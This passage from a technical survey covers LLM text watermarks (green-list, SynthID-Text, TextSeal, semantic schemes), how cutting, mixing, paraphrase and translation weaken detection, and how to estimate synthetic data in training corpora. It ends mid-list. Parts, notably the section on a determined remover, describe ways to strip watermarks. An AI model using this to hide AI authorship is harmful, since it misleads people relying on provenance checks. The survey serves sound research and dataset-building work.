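A word-choice watermark is more vulnerable when text is shortened. If a detector reads N tokens, of which n are marked, the evidence grows in proportion to n and random variation grows with √N, so the detector's score is roughly proportional to n/√N.

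Suppose a marked article of 800 tokens scores six standard deviations above chance. Removing 30% of its lines reduces the score to about five, which is still strong evidence. A 200-token excerpt alone scores about three. If someone quotes that excerpt in an otherwise human-written page of 800 tokens, the page scores only 1.5, which is easy to mistake for chance. Mixing therefore does more damage here than cutting. A detector can search the page in short windows to find the excerpt, but each extra window raises the risk of a false alarm.

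Newer cleaning tools make finer edits than the old rules. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to extract a page's text and then keep it, delete it, cut lines and phrases from it, or rewrite it. Cutting mainly gives the detector less text to work with, because the remaining words are unchanged, whereas rewriting replaces the words.

Splitting shortens the marked span again. CroissantLLM trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the books in the trap study, which averaged 98,000 tokens, each became about 48 pieces. A builder should run watermark detectors on pages before cutting or splitting them, and keep the scores with the resulting pieces.

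### Provenance fields in text corpora

Keeping a record of each page's source takes few resources, but common tools don't encourage it. Huang and Lam (2025), in *PRITES*, found that web-scraping tools generally store the server's response only temporarily and discard it after extracting the data they need. The introductory tutorials for rvest, a popular scraping library, teach users to do the same. Information about failed requests can also be lost, so a dataset builder may not be able to tell whether a site had no marked pages or the scraper never reached them.

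A text corpus can keep a record of where its texts came from even after duplicates are removed. RefinedGAW, for example, reduces 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts, but keeps a summary for each text of the web addresses and crawls in which it appeared, its capture times and the number of captures. It also links different versions of a text from the same address.

Capture times help find synthetic data. A text that a crawler first saved in 2019 can't carry a watermark that Anthropic introduced in 2026, so any positive result from the watermark's detector must be a false alarm. If a dataset builder keeps only one copy of a text and its date, that copy may be a recent repost, which would make an old human text look as if it could have come from Claude. RefinedGAW's method avoids this by keeping the dates of all the copies. An old web address with a recent capture date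 is weaker evidence that the text is old, because the site's owner may have replaced it.

RefinedGAW computes its exact hash without normalising characters, so a mark of even one invisible character makes two otherwise identical documents count as different. Both stay in the dataset with separate histories. A builder could connect them by computing a second hash from a normalised copy of each document, leaving the stored text unchanged.

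Licences are harder to recover than addresses or dates. The Data Provenance Initiative, which audits AI training datasets, documented licensing and attribution problems in widely used corpora. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that missing or ambiguous metadata makes compliance and reproducibility harder. A web address isn't enough to establish the licence, since the page may have changed its terms or copied the text from somewhere else. The builder should save the licence notice during the crawl, because extracting the text may remove it.

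A record of the cuts is also worth keeping. ReScraper's output lists the lines and phrases to remove, so a builder who saves this list with the original text can later restore the full passage and run a new detector on it. For pages from Common Crawl, it may be enough to store a pointer to the archived WARC record instead of a second copy of the page.

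## Detecting a text watermark after paraphrase or translation

Paraphrase and translation change a text's wording, while ordinary cleaning does not. How much of a word-choice watermark remains depends on how many words the rewriter keeps and how the scheme links each word to those before it.

### The green-list score

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known scheme. Before the model picks a token, software combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the score of every green token, which makes the model pick green tokens more often. The lists change at every step, so no word is favoured throughout a text.

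A detector with the key and the same tokeniser can rebuild the lists without running the model. It counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)),

where G is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text in tokens and g the green share of the vocabulary. An unmarked text should have about gT green tokens. The numerator is the excess over that number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text.

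A text of 200 tokens with g = 0.25 would have about 50 green tokens by chance. If half the tokens are green, G is 100 and z is 50/6.12, or about 8.2, which is practically impossible by chance.

Suppose a paraphrase of the same length leaves the pattern in only a fifth of the tokens. Half of those 40 tokens are still green, and the other 160 are green at the chance rate, so the total is 20 + 40 = 60 and z falls to about 1.6. Roughly one unmarked text in twenty would score that high. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a paraphrase would need about 1,200 tokens to reach z = 4, a score that about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach by chance.

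The average score reaches 4 at 1,200 tokens, so only about half of such paraphrases would pass that threshold at that length. For nine out of ten to pass, the text would need about 2,150 tokens.

The example also treats tokens as independent, so a real detector has to ignore repeated phrases. It assumes that exactly a quarter of the tokens in unmarked text are green with the key in use, but the earlier evidence on unlucky keys shows that this is not guaranteed. It assumes that half of the original's tokens were green, but code or a list of facts would have fewer. It also assumes that a long paraphrase keeps the same share of the pattern as a short one.

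### Why one changed word affects its neighbours

A token counts as evidence only if the detector rebuilds the list the generator used, so the tokens just before it must also be unchanged. Suppose an edit keeps each token with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. The evidence then survives at 49% of positions (0.7²) if the list depends on one preceding token, and at 17% (0.7⁵) if it depends on four. According to Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Claude's watermark derives its random choices from the key and the four previous words.

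Paraphrasers usually damage a watermark less than this calculation suggests, because they keep some phrases whole. In *AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), detectors found SynthID-Text in 68% to 71% of English texts after a language model had paraphrased them, but in only 6% to 12% after small edits scattered through the text. The share of words changed is therefore a poor guide to how much of the watermark remains.

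A shorter context makes a watermark more robust but also makes its pattern easier for outsiders to learn. In the extreme case, the list never changes. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, describe this version as highly robust but vulnerable to reverse engineering, which could let someone remove or forge the mark.

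### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, doesn't give any token a fixed bonus. It holds a tournament among tokens that the model might have picked anyway:

1. Software combines the key with the preceding tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a pseudo-random value of 0 or 1 for each of m rounds.
2. It draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's own probabilities. Likely words may appear many times.
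3. The candidates meet in pairs. In each pair, the one with the higher value for that round goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The model outputs the winner of the last round.

In practice the software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly instead of drawing all the candidates.

Suppose the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% probability each, and only "overcast" has a 1 in the first round. "Grey" wins only if both candidates in the pair are "grey", so "overcast" wins 75% of the time. With a different key, "grey" could have the advantage. Averaged over keys, each word keeps its 50% probability, and researchers call such a scheme distortion-free. If the model had given "overcast" a probability of 1%, the same advantage would have raised it only to about 2%, which is why predictable text carries so little of the watermark.

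The detector looks up the values of the tokens in the text. Unmarked text should average 0.5 in every round, and marked text should average more. In the example with two equally likely words, the first-round average for marked text is 0.625. Later rounds add less evidence because earlier ones have narrowed the choice, so a detector can give the later rounds less weight. It then compares the weighted total with the mean and standard deviation expected for unmarked text, much as the green-list test does.

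Google DeepMind also designed a detector that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue against using this type of detector for evidence that might support an accusation, because a learned score doesn't come with a known false-positive rate. They also found that this type of detector became much less accurate on kinds of text it hadn't been trained on. A web corpus contains many kinds of text, so the objection applies to dataset builders too.

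### How TextSeal works

Meta's TextSeal watermark builds on an earlier method called Gumbel-max sampling. The software gives each candidate token a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1, again computed from the key and the preceding tokens. It then picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

For example, suppose "grey" has R = 0.6 and "overcast" has R = 0.9. If each word has a probability of 50%, their values are 0.36 and 0.81, so the model writes "overcast". If "grey" has a probability of 99%, its value is about 0.60 and the value for "overcast" is almost zero, so the model writes "grey" despite its lower R. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the tokens in the text. The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

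A practical drawback of Gumbel-max is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. TextSeal adds variety by choosing between two keys at random for each token, using one 90% of the time by default. The detector combines the evidence for both keys. The researchers calculate that using two keys lowers the test score by about 10% compared with using one.

The detector can also give more weight to positions where the model had several plausible next tokens. A small helper model estimates the uncertainty at each position. In Meta's tests, this weighting lowered the typical p-value from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁶·². Using the full 27-billion-parameter generator for the estimates lowered it to 10⁻⁸·², but needed about 50 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 1.4.

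A watermark in a short text can be hard to detect even before anyone edits the text. In a five-language test where prompts asked for answers of 50 to 150 words, TextSeal's overall detection rate was 63% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The rate ranged from 51% in Japanese to 83% in Arabic.

### Paraphrase

Two comparisons from 2026 cover the schemes most relevant to current products. Schäfer and colleagues had a small language model write 200-token texts, then asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them with the same meaning and tone. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked two models' replies to English and Chinese chat prompts and had DeepSeek-V4 Flash rewrite them. They tested five watermark keys and reported the worst result. A third study, *AliMark* (2026), ran 12-sentence texts through four paraphrasing systems.

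| Study | Processing | Text length | False-positive rate | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues | English paraphrase | 200 tokens | 1% | Green list 20%, SynthID-Text 42% |
| *AliMark* | Paraphrase by four systems | 12 sentences | 1% | Green list 0–0.2% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | English paraphrase | Chat replies (200–300 tokens in development tests) | 1% | SynthID-Text 68–71%, TextSeal 66–70% |
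| Gloaguen and colleagues | Chinese paraphrase | As above | 1% | SynthID-Text 53–72%, TextSeal 56–74% |

Detection rates were all much higher for unaltered text. Schäfer and colleagues detected 99.9% of texts with either mark before paraphrasing, and *AliMark* detected every text with the green-list mark.

The worked example fits the first row fairly well. If a fifth of the pattern survives in 200 tokens, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate should find about a quarter of the texts, and the measured detection rate for the green list was 20%. The example doesn't fit the results in *AliMark*, where almost none of the pattern survived. The studies used different generators and paraphrasers, so the green list has no single survival rate.

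The same is true of SynthID-Text, at 42% in one study and about 70% in the other. A provider's single figure for "paraphrasing" therefore means little without the text length and the rewriter used. Gloaguen and colleagues add that the SynthID-Text configuration they tested failed their check for keys that produce too many false alarms, which slightly inflates its results.

A watermark is easier to detect after paraphrase when the text is longer. In an older study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked text. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to find the green-list watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. The worked example gives a similar length for a similarly strict test.

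*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) had two models paraphrase 1,500-token texts up to eight times. After the eighth round, its detector still had an AUC of 91.2%, although the text had become much worse. But AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss many watermarked texts when the threshold allows few false alarms.

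Watermark designers may be able to reduce these losses. Gloaguen and colleagues gave AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a set of tests and let them invent watermarks. The most robust of the 52 schemes the agents submitted, ConcordMark, reached 82% to 83% after English paraphrase and 77% to 82% after Chinese paraphrase. Its detector also runs the language model.

Some of the agents' ideas address the problem of changed neighbours directly. One treats related words as a single unit, so that swapping one for another doesn't affect the choice of the next word. Another uses a shorter context for rare words. The tests didn't cover security, though, so it is unknown how well ConcordMark resists people who try to learn or forge the pattern.

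### Translation

Translation replaces nearly every token. Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini translate their 200-token English texts and set the detection threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on unmarked English. They detected the green-list mark in 2.7% of the German translations and 1.9% of the French ones, and SynthID-Text in 2.3% of the German and 2.5% of the French. These rates are barely above the 1% expected by chance.

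That 1% applies only to English. Unmarked German text could score higher or lower with the same key, and the study didn't set a separate German threshold. The detector for one scheme, UnbiasedWM, flagged 17% of the German translations, even though the scheme makes no use of meaning. The watermark may have survived translation, or German text may score higher with that detector. A dataset builder would need unmarked text in every language in the corpus to tell the difference.

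Translating a text into another language and back does less damage to the watermark, because many of the original words return. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, again at a false-positive rate of 1%, detectors found SynthID-Text in 60% to 84% of English chat replies after this round trip, and TextSeal in 65% to 78%. In Chinese replies, they found SynthID-Text in only 21% to 24% and TextSeal in only 26% to 28%. Detection rates for ConcordMark were higher in both languages, at 81% to 89% in English and 47% to 55% in Chinese.

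The EU Code classes such round trips as ordinary processing. The Chinese results show how much a robustness claim can depend on the test language. They also show that surviving a round trip is no evidence that a mark would survive one-way translation, the kind a multilingual dataset builder would produce.

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024) found that existing watermarks did not stay consistent across languages and proposed one of the meaning-based alternatives described below.

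### Summaries and mixed documents

Phan and colleagues list summarising among the common changes made to watermarked text, but the comparisons above concentrate on paraphrase and translation. Under the green-list formula, an 800-token article that is half green has a z of about 16. A 150-token summary made of sentences copied from it would still score about 7. If the summariser rewrites freely and leaves the pattern in a fifth of the tokens, the summary scores about 1.4. The score falls because rewriting weakens the evidence per token and shortening leaves fewer tokens. These are estimates, and a real summariser could keep more or less of the pattern.

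Mixing marked text with human text is better studied. Sander and colleagues inserted a marked 400-token passage, without paraphrasing it, into unmarked Wikipedia text. A TextSeal test on the whole document gave a p-value below 0.01 only for documents up to about 4,000 tokens long. A search for the marked passage still gave a p-value below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where the passage made up only 3.3% of the document.

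The search tries only windows of 64, 128, 256 tokens and so on, moving each along by half its length. For a 12,000-token document, this makes about 750 windows. The detector multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows, then by three because it also tries two other strategies. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ would become about 0.00002, which is still strong evidence.

The search works less well when the marked text is scattered. In documents of 8,000 tokens, it found the 400 marked tokens when they were in one, two or three pieces. Performance fell with five pieces of about 80 tokens each, because no piece had a strong enough signal to make up for the number of places searched. The tests also used sampling settings that strengthen the watermark, so results on typical chatbot text may be worse. A paraphrased passage would also need to be longer to be detected.

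For a web corpus, this favours searching long pages for pasted AI passages over looking for single AI sentences scattered through a person's writing.

### Watermarks based on meaning

A semantic watermark depends on the text's meaning, which a paraphrase or translation is supposed to preserve. The software represents meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers from a model that gives similar numbers to words or passages with similar meanings.

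The SIR watermark uses an embedding of the preceding text to choose which words to favour, so rewording that text changes the choice only a little. X-SIR, from He and colleagues, also groups words with similar meanings and favours or disfavours each group as a whole. SemStamp works on whole sentences. The model writes a sentence, SemStamp checks whether the sentence's embedding falls in a region that the key allows, and the model tries again if it doesn't.

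DEW, a new scheme from Schäfer and colleagues, applies a secret transformation to the embeddings of each candidate word and its context, then compares the results. The more similar they are, the more DEW raises the word's score. "Overcast" and "cloudy" have similar embeddings, so they receive similar scores, and so may their German translations. The evidence therefore weakens gradually as the wording changes, instead of disappearing as soon as one token differs.

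The table shows results for 200-token texts at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, with SynthID-Text for comparison. Preference is the share of pairs in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the marked text minus the share in which it preferred the unmarked one. For DEW, the detection and preference figures come from the stronger of two settings.

| Scheme | After paraphrase | After translation into German | Preference | Seconds to generate | Seconds to detect |
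|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 42% | 2% | −0.2% | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| SIR | 63% | 21% | −26% | 7.2 | 0.28 |
| X-SIR | 59% | 29% | −20% | 6.0 | 0.20 |
| ATW | 65% | 1% | −5% | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| DEW | 54% | 52% | −11% | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| k-SemStamp | 24% | 0.1% | +9% | 56.8 | 0.06 |

Most of these schemes survive paraphrase better than SynthID-Text, but not by much. Only DEW detected more than half of the German translations, and it detected 30% of the French ones. The caution about thresholds set on English applies to all the translation figures. A scheme's resistance to paraphrase is also a poor guide to its resistance to translation, since ATW had the best paraphrase result and almost the worst German one.

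Watermarking usually lowers text quality or slows generation. GPT-4o-mini rated unmarked text clearly better than text watermarked with SIR. Generation took 3.8 seconds without a watermark and 15 times as long with k-SemStamp, a later version of SemStamp, because of its repeated attempts. However, k-SemStamp got the best preference score, so semantic watermarks don't always make text worse. Optimised software could reduce some of these times. SynthID-Text added about 12% to generation time in these tests, but at most 1.1% in Meta's own measurements.

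Detection speed matters more to dataset builders. At the speeds in the table, ATW's detector would take one machine about 190 years to check a billion 200-token texts. DEW would take about a year and a half, and SynthID-Text about eight months.

Meaning-based detectors also depend on the exact embedding model the generator used. Phan and colleagues point out that someone has to store these models, track their versions and make them findable for as long as the text circulates. A key is much easier to preserve. Sander and colleagues left semantic marks out of their comparison because the extra models make the marks harder to deploy.

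Tests of semantic watermarks are becoming more demanding. *SemField* (2026) includes a rewrite meant to keep only a document's overall meaning and none of its sentence structure. The watermark in Claude's text is still token-based.

### What a determined remover can do

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. They define a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the content.

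The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still a good answer to the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and that a long enough series of them can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

The proof treats the series of changes as a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the walk's position hardly depends on where it began, so the final text is close to a random good answer chosen without the key. A usable detector must rarely flag such answers, to avoid too many false alarms, so it will rarely flag the final text either. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it also covers semantic watermarks. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

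Either assumption can fail. Judging the quality of a long technical report may be as hard as writing it. Some prompts have few good answers, or answers so different from one another that no series of small changes connects them. But a prompt with few good answers also leaves little room for a watermark. The researchers expect the first assumption to become easier to meet as models improve, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. The theorem also doesn't imply that removal takes little work. The walk may need many steps, with a quality check at each, and a provider could reasonably aim to make removal take more work than writing the text with an unmarked model.

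This result is much less informative about ordinary processing. A dataset builder rewrites a page once, usually with one model and one prompt, and stops when the text is clean, without continuing until it is independent of the original. A faithful rewrite is supposed to stay close to its source. The proof therefore doesn't establish how often a watermark survives a single paraphrase, and watermarks that withstand a limited set of changes remain possible.

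The theorem still applies to a watermark that survives a single paraphrase 80% of the time, and that rate is weak evidence that the watermark would survive a rival's attempts to hide distillation.

### Rewriting as a preparation step

Researchers used to test rewriting as an attack, but dataset builders now do it to improve their data. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues used a language model to restate web pages in styles such as encyclopedia prose or questions and answers. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* dataset, released soon after, had about 6.3 trillion tokens, including about 1.9 trillion generated by language models.

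ReScraper, the small cleaning model described earlier, is a newer and more selective example. Yu and colleagues trained it to rewrite mainly pages that it would otherwise delete but that have some educational content. Removing the rewritten pages shrank their final dataset by about 11%, from 7.44 billion to 6.62 billion tokens, and lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's benchmark score by 7.8% in relative terms. Builders therefore have a good reason to keep rewriting pages, regardless of how it affects watermarks.

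No published study appears to have measured how many text watermarks survive the rewriting step of a real training pipeline. The papers on these datasets evaluate the quality of the text and the models trained on it. Yu and colleagues report that ReScraper's rewrites are close to their sources, with an average BERTScore of 0.89 out of 1. But BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, and two texts can mean the same thing without sharing the runs of words that a token-based watermark depends on.

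The paraphrase tests are the nearest substitute for direct tests of pipeline rewriting, but they may overstate how well a watermark survives. Their rewriters were instructed to preserve the content of fluent AI text. A pipeline that turns an article into questions and answers also changes its structure. ReScraper's rewrites tend to be shorter than their sources. But ReScraper leaves 56% of pages unchanged or with only small amounts removed, and a watermark in those pages should mostly survive.

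Rewriting also creates synthetic data. If the builder uses an open-weight model without a watermark, a rewritten human article becomes unmarked AI text, and a rewritten Claude article may lose its mark. The builder knows which pages went through the rewriter, so a label on each one would record the AI involvement that a watermark detector can no longer find.

The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could generate marked and unmarked articles with a known key, put both through a real rewriter and compare the scores. Because they could combine scores across articles, they wouldn't need to detect the watermark in every article individually. With the green-list settings used above, about 100 rewritten texts of 200 tokens each would give a combined z of 4 even if only a twentieth of the pattern survived.

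## Finding synthetic data in a training corpus

A finished corpus may contain AI text with a readable mark, AI text that has lost its mark and AI text that never had one. A dataset builder can test each document or estimate how much of the corpus is synthetic.

### Why synthetic data matters

The main worry is model collapse, a loss of quality that can build up when models train on the output of earlier models. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write training data for the next model, and repeated this for several generations. The models gradually lost the rare words, facts and styles in the tails of the original distribution, and their overall quality fell too. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes such a process as ending in a useless model.

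Rare material disappears first because each generation of models trains on only a sample of the previous generation's output. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A model trained on no mentions of the disease can't pass it on to the next model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two more errors that accumulate: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

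Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that such experiments discard the real data at each step. On the web, by contrast, many old pages stay online alongside new AI text. When the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models didn't collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had also seen much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data.

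A simplified calculation shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and learning from one batch of data adds an error with variance v. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, the errors add up, and the tenth model's variance is 10v. If each model learns from the real batch plus all the synthetic batches so far, the new error in batch i counts only 1/i as much. The tenth model's variance is then

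v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55v,

and it never exceeds 1.65v, however many generations follow.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Ten batches of natural data would have reduced the variance to 0.1v, so the accumulated corpus does about 15 times worse by that standard. The model stays usable but gains nothing from the extra data.

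By 2026 the debate had shifted to when mixing real and synthetic data is safe. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Stability also depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data and the growth of the training set. According to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), most studies have examined training on synthetic data alone, which is the least realistic case for a web corpus. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied models that received some fresh real data in every round and found that errors still accumulated when only 10% of the data was fresh. These findings do not give model builders a safe ratio of real to synthetic data.

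Synthetic text can also be useful, and builders add it on purpose, as Nvidia did in Nemotron-CC. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, found no loss of accuracy from contaminated data in a small fine-tuning test. They also point out that the advice to keep real data alongside synthetic data is difficult to apply because it assumes the builder can tell them apart.

### Flagging documents one by one

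The simplest approach is to run a watermark detector on every document and remove what it flags. How many of the flags are right depends on how common marked text is:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of documents with a mark, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. In the earlier example from Phan and colleagues, with p at 0.1%, t at 90% and f at 0.1%, precision is 47.4%. The table extends that example of a million documents to corpora with more marked text, and to a detector that finds only 20% of it, as can happen after paraphrase.

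| Share marked | True flags | False flags | Precision | Precision at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 900 | 99.0% | 95.7% |

Low precision matters less when cleaning a corpus than when accusing a company or an author. Deleting all 1,899 flagged documents in the first row would remove only 0.1% of the unmarked text. Phan and colleagues similarly write that an internal flag, a public label and a legal claim need different standards of evidence.

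Testing for several providers' marks lowers precision. If a builder tries K independent keys, each with a false-positive rate of f, the chance that an unmarked document matches at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. With ten keys at 0.1% each, the false flags in the first row rise from 999 to about 9,950. If the corpus still has 1,000 marked documents in total, precision falls to about 8%.

The builder can compensate by setting the false-positive rate for each of the ten keys to 0.01%, which brings the total back to about 0.1%. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, detection falls from 90% to about 74%. The number of keys also tends to grow, because when a provider changes its key, the old one is still needed to detect older text. Capture dates help because the builder can skip any key introduced after a page was captured.

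### Estimating the share instead

A builder who wants to know how much of the corpus is synthetic doesn't need to know which flags are wrong, only how often the detector makes each kind of error. The flagged share q consists of true flags and false ones, so q = pt + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the detector flags 1.0% of a corpus, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 60%. The marked share is then (1.0 − 0.1)/(60 − 0.1), or about 1.5%. If only 40% of the synthetic text carries a mark the builder can test for, the synthetic share is 1.5/0.4, or about 3.8%.

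Measuring the flagged share takes far fewer tests than filtering does. With a random sample of 10,000 documents, a flagged share of 1.0% would have a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points. The inputs are a much bigger source of error, as the table shows by changing one input at a time.

| Assumption | Marked share | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| False-positive rate 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
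| False-positive rate 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection rate 20% | 4.5% | 11.3% |
| 20% of synthetic text has a testable mark | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 80% of synthetic text has a testable mark | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The errors can also combine. Suppose the builder knows only that the false-positive rate is between 0.05% and 0.5%, the detection rate between 30% and 80%, and the share with a testable mark between 20% and 60%. The synthetic share could then be from about 1% to 16%, and testing more documents wouldn't narrow the range.

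Such wide ranges are realistic. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for textGrain at a target false-positive rate of 1%. On psychology text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was much lower for mathematics, and it fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. At a 17% detection rate, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimated share by about six points.

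False-positive rates can be even further from their targets. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with classifiers that detect AI style instead of watermarks. They set one classifier to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On old web pages, where nearly every flag had to be wrong, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Its detection rate ranged from 66% to 100% across different collections of English AI text.

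A builder can measure two of the inputs directly. They can find the false-positive rate by running the detector on pages that a crawler saved before the provider began marking its output, provided those pages resemble the rest of the corpus. They can find the detection rate by putting known marked text through the same cleaning steps as the corpus and then running the detector on it.

The share of synthetic text with a testable mark is harder to measure. It is probably low for OpenAI text, because OpenAI marks ChatGPT's output by default only in the EU and marks API output only if the customer asks. One could estimate the share by collecting pages that a reliable classifier identifies as AI-written, counting how many have a watermark, and correcting for the watermark detector's errors. The estimate would still be biased if the classifier recognises some models' writing more easily than others'.

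### Who can run the detectors

All this depends on the builder having a detector. Claude's is in private preview. Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and selected companies that have to check marks on their own Claude output. A company preparing a commercial training set doesn't obviously fit any of these groups, though Anthropic plans to widen access.

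OpenAI considers applications for its text detector case by case. According to Rijo, the detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. This result is enough for the formula above, but a corpus builder can't choose a stricter threshold. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source, which would help other developers mark their own text. Outsiders would still need OpenAI's key to find OpenAI's watermark.

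Images and audio are easier to check, but only in small numbers. On 6 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector portal to anyone who signs in. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the portal accepts images, video and audio and recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The portal doesn't check text, its terms ban bulk checking by software, and it has daily limits. Google says people make about a million verification requests a day. At that rate, checking a billion-image dataset would take almost three years.

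Other companies offer less. In August 2026, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, an audit by Indicator and WITNESS, looked for public detectors at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and Suno. It left out Anthropic, which doesn't generate photorealistic images or video. Indicator found detectors for six companies and, after 243 tests, reported that only one had correctly identified all the images from its own company's generator. New rules in California and the EU had taken effect ten days before the audit appeared, so some of the missing detectors may have been late.

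The situation for text had not improved much by December. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson welcomed the law but was "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. The interoperability the EU requires by February 2027 should make it easier to find the right detector, but it doesn't by itself give dataset builders permission to send that detector millions of documents.

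They may not need that permission to make an estimate, because a sample of 10,000 documents is enough. A builder could ask each provider to test one sample and return the scores. Filtering would require access to the whole corpus or a detector that the builder can run locally.

### Classifiers that need no watermark

A classifier looks for patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing, so it needs no key and can detect text from models that don't mark their output. Visokay and colleagues used two classifiers, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram is a small language model that its developer fine-tuned on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how unexpected a text is under one language model and divides this by how unexpected another model's predictions for the same text are under the first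 model. This ratio tends to be lower for AI text than for human text.

Open Pangram and Binoculars had similar detection rates on RAID, a benchmark of English AI text mostly from 2023, at 72% and 73%. On text that people had written together with an AI model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Neither did well outside English, with detection rates of 36% and 15%.

Pangram's paid model, Pangram 4, is considerably better than Open Pangram. On RAID it caught 96% of the texts Open Pangram had caught and 64% of the ones Open Pangram had missed, or about 87% overall. It caught 71% of the non-English AI text. It flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. Two errors are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, but it is unlikely to be above 0.04% for such pages. The rate could be higher for recent human writing if people have picked up habits from AI prose.

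Price is the main obstacle to using Pangram 4 on a whole corpus. Its developer charges by the word, and Visokay and colleagues could afford to run it only on samples. Open Pangram is free to run and processed about 30 texts a second in their setup. At that speed, a billion pages would take roughly a year, or a few days on 100 such machines.

Filtering with Open Pangram would remove human text unevenly. At the setting Visokay and colleagues used, it would discard more than a quarter of human-written bilingual pages. Its false alarms also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector sometimes responds to a site's template instead of the writing. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* mentions research showing that biased sample selection can speed up collapse. A careless filter could therefore worsen the loss of variety it was meant to prevent.

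Writers can also make AI text harder to recognise by having a model imitate a particular author's style. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that three detectors tested by Epoch AI, a research group, caught nearly all the text from simple prompts but missed these imitations far more often. Scientific writing was the hardest to classify. A low false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how much AI text a filter leaves behind.

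SynthSentry takes a different approach and scores a whole corpus, or a section of it, in four steps:

1. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. AI text usually has less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement.
2. It averages each measure over the collection, leaving out the most extreme documents.
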